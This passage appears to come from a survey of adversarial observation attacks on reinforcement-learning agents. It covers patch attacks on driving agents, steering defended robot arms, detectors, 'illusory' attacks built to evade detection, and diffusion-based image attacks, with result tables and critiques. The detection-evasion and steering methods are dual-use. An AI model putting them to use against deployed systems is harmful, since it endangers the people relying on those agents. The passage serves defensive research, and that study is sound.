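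*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes patch attacks in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The attacker designed one patch to steer the car left into the opposing lane and another to make it miss a right turn by driving straight on. The first patch made the network of a driving agent called TCP aim to the left, but the car stayed in its lane. TCP passes its network's predictions through a conventional controller and hand-written rules, which never sent the command to turn left.

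The researchers then inserted the false aim directly, which is equivalent to a perfect attack on the network, but the rules still determined the steering. The patch made the car leave its lane only when they disabled the rules. At the right turn, the attack failed even with the rules disabled.

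## Attacks on defended agents

Most defences against observation attacks aim to protect the victim's reward, and researchers usually test them with attacks that lower it. An attacker who wants one particular behaviour may get past such a defence. Yamabe and colleagues tested this directly by trying to steer defended robots into performing the opposite task. Studies of attack detection, detection evasion and the drawbacks of robustness have measured only lost reward or detection rates, so they give only indirect evidence about steering.

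### Three ways to protect reward

*Adversarial training* exposes the agent to attacks while it is learning. In ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with the SA-RL attack, the defender alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the current agent and training the agent under that attack. The agent learns to earn reward despite false observations.

*Policy smoothing* trains the agent so that small changes in observation change its actions little. SA-PPO, also by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training objective for each state s the agent visits:

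λ max KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)).

The maximum runs over the false states ŝ in B(s), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximum takes too long to compute, so the method uses an upper bound. The penalty reduces the number of actions the attacker can force, and it involves neither the reward nor any attacker's goal.

*Certified defences* come with a proof that the return will stay above some level under any attack within the budget. One of them, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it, which partly drowns out the attacker's changes. Suppose the return exceeds a certain threshold with probability p when there is noise but no attack. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total ℓ₂ size of at most B, the return still exceeds the threshold with probability at least

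Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 74% if B = σ and 36% if B = 2σ. An attacker who can make a change of size b at each of H steps has B = b√H. With b = σ/10, the guarantee is therefore 74% for 100 steps and 36% for 400, so it weakens as the horizon grows.

A guarantee about return doesn't restrict an attacker who doesn't care about return. Suppose a car earns 100 points per trip and a certified defence guarantees at least 90. If an attacker makes the car stop at a particular shop and this lowers its score to 95, the guarantee still holds. Hussenot and colleagues' "helpful" attacks even raised the victim's score. The formula can also certify events other than a high return, so a defender could certify that the car will probably stay away from that shop. But the defender would have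 to know in advance which outcome to rule out.

Protecting the reward is sometimes enough to prevent an attacker from steering the agent. A robot can't close a window and also earn full reward for opening it, so a defence that preserved the robot's return against every attack would also have prevented most of the steering in Yamabe and colleagues' experiments.

### Steering defended robots

Yamabe and colleagues also proposed a defence, *time-discounted robust training* (TDRT). It multiplies SA-PPO's penalty at step t by γ^t, so it smooths the policy most at the start of an episode. They based it on their theorem that the policy's sensitivity at early steps contributes most to the bound on the attacker's gain.

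They trained robot arms with each defence and attacked them with the same budget as before, 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the highest average return on the attacker's task that any attack or random noise achieved in their full results.

| Attacker's task | No defence | Adversarial training (ATLA) | Uniform smoothing (SA-PPO) | Time-discounted smoothing (TDRT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,378 | 485 | 482 |
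| Open window | 566 | 586 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,607 | 1,158 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 534 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 712 |

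Smoothing usually stopped attacks from steering the victim. On the window-closing task, SA-RL scored 4,505 against the undefended victim, 4,270 after adversarial training and 482 after time-discounted smoothing. Random noise scored 422 against the time-discounted victim, so SA-RL did little better than noise.

Adversarial training protected the victim well on pulling the handle and locking the door, but it made both faucet victims easier to steer. On closing the faucet, the best attack covered 65% of the gap between random noise and the target policy without a defence, and 81% after adversarial training. On opening the faucet, the share rose from 52% to 95%.

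Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the defender not knowing the attacker's goal. That can't be the whole reason, because a victim steered into the opposite task also loses the reward that adversarial training is supposed to protect. These victims had apparently learned to withstand the attackers they met in training but not others. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found similar evidence with PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that trains against the PA-AD attack. On HalfCheetah, its return fell from 6,289 to 3,414 under random noise alone.

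Belaire and colleagues instead train an agent to minimise *regret*, the difference between its expected return without an attacker and with one. In practice, the agent avoids actions that would earn much less if the true state were slightly different from the observed one. A car trained this way might keep a greater distance from other vehicles in case its distance sensor is wrong. Under the same random noise, the agent kept 4,387 of its 4,426 points on HalfCheetah. But robustness to noise evidently doesn't imply robustness to steering. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, which used their own implementation of the defence because the original code wasn't public, attackers scored 4,261 on closing the window and 4,254 on opening the faucet. Without a defence, they scored only 3,031 on the faucet task.

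Belaire and colleagues also tested defended driving agents with the strategically timed attack. Without an attack, all the agents scored about 22 points. RADIAL, which learns to keep its actions stable under small perturbations, changed its action in only 5% of the attack attempts, but its score fell to 4.16. One regret-based agent changed its action in 60% of the attempts and still scored 20.1. They conclude that this smoothing makes successful attacks rarer without making them less harmful. But the RADIAL figures are hard to reconcile. The table lists six attempts, and if that means six per episode, at most 30% of the episodes contained a changed action. The average score should then have been above about 15, unless some episodes scored far below zero.

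Time-discounted smoothing also reduced steering in Yamabe and colleagues' other environments but did not eliminate it. When the attacker tried to make moderately fast MuJoCo robots run faster, the defence cut the largest gain in return by 71% on Ant, 66% on HalfCheetah and 51% on Hopper. In the mazes with image observations, PA-AD raised the score of undefended victims from about 0.4 to more than 0.9, but reached only 0.58 and 0.63 against the defended victims.

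### Where time-discounted smoothing fails

Yamabe and colleagues' summary lists 1,928 as the best attack score against the time-discounted victim on the handle-pressing task, but their detailed results include a score of 4,067 for SA-RL. Time-discounted smoothing therefore failed on two of the ten tasks, pressing the handle and closing the drawer, while uniform smoothing protected the victims on both.

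In the drawer-closing attack, the victim had learned to open the drawer. Uniform smoothing protected it but cut its return on its own task from 4,714 to 2,156. Yamabe and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ = 0.1, uniform smoothing left the victim with a return of 4,129, but the attacker scored 4,809. With λ = 0.2, the attacker scored 5, but the victim's return fell to 2,183. With time-discounted smoothing, the attacker scored at least 4,592 at all five strengths they tried.

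For the drawer, the attack must have worked almost from the start, when the smoothing was strongest. The attacker scored 4,860 of a possible 5,000 points, a loss equivalent to only 14 steps without reward, so it cannot have waited for the time-discounted penalty to fade.

The main advantage of time-discounting is better performance without an attack. Averaged over the ten tasks, the victims' return in that setting was 28.2% higher than with uniform smoothing. Two tasks, with gains of 96.5% and 82.5%, account for much of this average, and the median gain was about 13%. The 96.5% gain was for the drawer victim that the defence failed to protect. Without that victim and the handle victim, the average gain was 19%. The 82.5% gain is more impressive because both methods protected that victim about equally well against attacks aimed at unlocking the door.

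These comparisons use the same λ for both methods. Since γ^t is below 1 after the first step, time-discounting also makes the smoothing weaker overall, and a lower λ would recover some performance for uniform smoothing too. In the window-opening task, the attacker scored 253 and the victim 4,219 under uniform smoothing with λ = 0.1. Under time-discounted smoothing with λ = 0.3, the attacker scored 254 and the victim 4,383. Time-discounting therefore raises the victim's score by 4% in this comparison, and by 7% when both methods use λ = 0.3.

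Across all ten tasks, uniform smoothing preserved about 77% of the undefended victims' average return and time-discounted smoothing about 93%. Adversarial training preserved almost all of it but gave much less protection.

### Detecting a steered victim

A defender can also look for signs of an attack while the agent is running. Each observation should follow from the previous one and the agent's action, so if a robot moves its arm left and then sees the arm further to the right, something is wrong.

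A longer attack gives a detector more chances to catch it. If the detector catches each forced action with probability 0.1, independently of the others, an attacker who needs three forced actions to win a point in Pong escapes detection 73% of the time, but one who needs 40 to steer a robot escapes only 1.5% of the time. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal steps will raise at least one false alarm in 99% of normal 500-step episodes, so it has to combine evidence from many steps.

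Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used the agent's own policy to compare expected and actual observations. (Three of them had also worked on the enchanting attack.) A network predicts the current video frame x̂ from earlier frames and actions. The detector then runs the policy on both the predicted frame and the observed frame x and adds up the differences over all actions:

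D = Σ |π(a|x̂) − π(a|x)|.

If D exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to moving up, staying put and moving down when given the predicted frame, but 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 when given the observed frame. D is 1.72, close to its maximum of 2. Any perturbation that forces a different action should raise D, whatever the attacker's goal, while pixel differences that don't affect the agent's choice hardly raise it.

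The earlier frames may also be perturbed, but Lin and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool the policy had little effect on the prediction network. They tested the detector on DQN agents in five Atari games, using three kinds of attack that perturbed half the steps. It generally did better than three detectors that examined one image at a time, and it could still recognise attacks that lasted 200 frames. However, the attackers didn't know about the detector, and one who did could try to mislead the prediction network too.

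*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* tests this harder case on five MuJoCo robots. One network learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations and raises an alarm when its reconstruction differs too much from the input. A second network then estimates the true observation and passes it to the unchanged policy. Both networks use information from earlier observations. The second learns from recorded data with added perturbations, so the robot never operates under attack during training.

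The tests include a version of the enchanting attack whose planner looks for actions that make the robot perform badly, not for a route to a chosen state, so the results measure only reward. The effect of the defence depended on how the robot had learned its policy:

| Robot | TD3 policy, attacked | TD3 policy, attacked and defended | PPO policy, attacked | PPO policy, attacked and defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
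| Hopper | 1,629 | 3,287 | 217 | 2,751 |
| Walker2d | 762 | 4,538 | 1,582 | 1,741 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,802 | 8,838 | 274 | 4,477 |
| Ant | 522 | 4,729 | 196 | 5,497 |
| Humanoid | 420 | 5,125 | 396 | 1,695 |

TD3 and PPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms. When attacked, the defended TD3 robots kept 81% to 99% of the return they earned without an attack, but the PPO robots kept 38% to 99%.

Attackers who know the defence can compute perturbations through the denoising network while keeping the detector's reconstruction error low. Across all the attacks tested, this lowered the defended robots' return by at most a further 28%. In 23 of 40 cases the return rose instead, by as much as 63%. An informed attacker can always use the original attack, so the best informed attack must do at least as much damage as the uninformed one. The search must therefore often have missed better attacks, and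 the true worst case may be well above 28%.

### Attacks that keep the story consistent

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attacker can achieve if the victim's whole history of observations and actions must look statistically normal. It requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of these histories without and with the attack to stay below a limit. In a *perfect* illusory attack, the divergence is zero, so no detector can identify the attack from the victim's history.

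The simplest example lasts one step. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces it to 0, but the victim then sees A in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third and will eventually detect the attack. The perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A in half the episodes when the state is B. The victim still sees A in one-third of episodes, but its expected return falls to 1/6, so the undetectable attack does five-sixths as much damage as always showing the wrong state.

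In longer episodes, the attacker chooses a false starting state and simulates how it would change in response to the victim's actual actions. For example, the victim might balance a simulated pole while the real one falls over.

This limit is much tighter for steering. If the distribution of histories doesn't change, neither does the distribution of the victim's action sequences. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start state, the actions determine where the victim ends up, so a perfect illusory attack can't make any outcome more likely. The attacker gains control only when the environment contains some randomness, by getting the victim to perform its usual action sequences in the wrong situations. If a car takes the left exit in 10% of episodes, the attacker can influence which episodes those are but can't raise the overall share.

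A real detector has limited data and an imperfect model, so an attacker can usually allow some divergence. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such illusory attacks on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah to lower the victim's return. Their detector compared observations with a learned model of the environment and accumulated the evidence over time, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught conventional attacks almost every time but rarely noticed the illusory ones. The conventional attacks did more damage than the illusory ones when the researchers ignored detection, but less when they counted every detected attack as a complete failure.

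Ten people also watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They usually recognised conventional attacks as suspicious, but their judgements of illusory attacks and normal episodes didn't differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

The same experiments show why defenders might need detection as well as robust policies. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, randomised smoothing improved the victims' performance under attack by 61% on average, and adversarial training by 10%. With a budget of 0.2, the improvements were only 15% and 8%.

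Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the limit on pixel changes in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. (This is a different group from those that developed PA-AD and the critical-point attack.) Their attack, SHIFT, can remove a pedestrian from a car's camera image or show the car on the far side of a crossing it hasn't reached. A diffusion model generates a plausible next image from the recent history. At each generation step, the attacker adjusts the image to make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. Another network keeps the result realistic.

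SHIFT-O bases each false image on the true history, so the image stays close to the real scene, but objects may vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I bases each false image on the images the victim has already seen, so the imaginary episode is consistent but drifts away from reality, and a single true image would expose the attack. Sun and colleagues argue that current attacks can satisfy at most two of three conditions: changing what the image means for the victim's decision, fitting the observed history, and staying close to the true scene.

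In the Atari game Freeway, an ordinary agent scores about 34 without an attack. The table compares three attacks on DP-DQN, a defended agent that uses a diffusion model to clean its observations.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 15 brightness levels | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

In Pong, SHIFT-I reduced the scores of all five defended agents to between −20 and −21. Some of these agents use policy smoothing, which only limits how the policy responds to images close to the true one. It gives no assurance about larger changes, such as the removal of a pedestrian from the image.

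Sun and colleagues also report strong results when SHIFT-I attacks only a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, the attacker still replaces the true observations with images from the imaginary episode, but doesn't steer those images towards causing harmful actions.

The attack could in principle steer a victim if the attacker replaced the victim's Q-values with values for the attacker's own goal. But the experiments measured only lost reward, and changing half of an agent's actions does not show that the attacker can choose which actions the agent takes.

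### What robustness costs

The most direct way to protect an agent's reward is to train it for the highest return under the worst possible attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (December 2025) measured the trade-off on four MuJoCo robots in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. The first pair of columns gives returns without an attack, and the second pair gives the lowest return under any of six attacks.

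| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Worst-case training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Worst-case training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Worst-case training reduced the ordinary return by between 32% and 72%. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable, because in their model the same policy is best with and without an attacker. However, the model excludes any perturbation that would change the best action. If the attacker can make two states that require different actions look identical, no policy can act correctly in both.

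Most of the performance loss has been attributed to the training process. A policy that performs well but is easy to attack gets a low score in worst-case training, so low-scoring regions separate the good robust policies from one another. Because training improves the policy in small steps, it can get stuck at a robust but mediocre one.

Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, trains against the perturbations that most change the policy's action probabilities, instead of those that most lower its return, and mixes in some ordinary training. Without an attack, its return was higher than that of ordinary training on Hopper and Walker2d, and 4% to 7% lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. Its worst return under attack ranged from 1,340 on Hopper to 3,181 on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues didn't test whether BARPO resists steering, but it might, since it makes the policy less sensitive to perturbations, as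 smoothing does.

Training on perturbed observations may also contribute less to robustness than how the agent chooses actions after training. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* separates these effects in an agent that keeps a list of all the true states compatible with its observations and actions so far. The agent finds each action's lowest Q-value across those states and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The Q-values measure the agent's own reward, so this rule does not protect against an outcome that only the attacker cares about.

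The main test uses a 5 × 5 grid. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the gold, and loses 10 for reaching a bomb and 1 for each step. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. For each run, "worst case" is the lowest return under any of 21 trained attackers or with no attack.

| Q-values learned from | Rule for choosing actions | No attack | Worst case |
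|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Perturbed observations, ordinary update | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Perturbed observations, ordinary update | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Perturbed observations, worst-case update | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Perturbed observations, worst-case update | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from the worst-case rule, and training on perturbed observations added little without it. But the rule made the agent so cautious that about 70% of its episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs that used both the worst-case update and the worst-case rule, the agent did worst when nobody attacked it.

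The agent's average return against attackers trained for its decision rule fell from −159 to −435 when those attackers could also see its list of possible states.

The defense reduced the score without an attack by much less on a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by only a quarter of a cell. The agent with the worst-case update and rule earned 3.7 points without an attack, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary agent. Under an attack that searched for the most damaging false position at each step, it earned 2.0, while the ordinary agent fell to −20.8.
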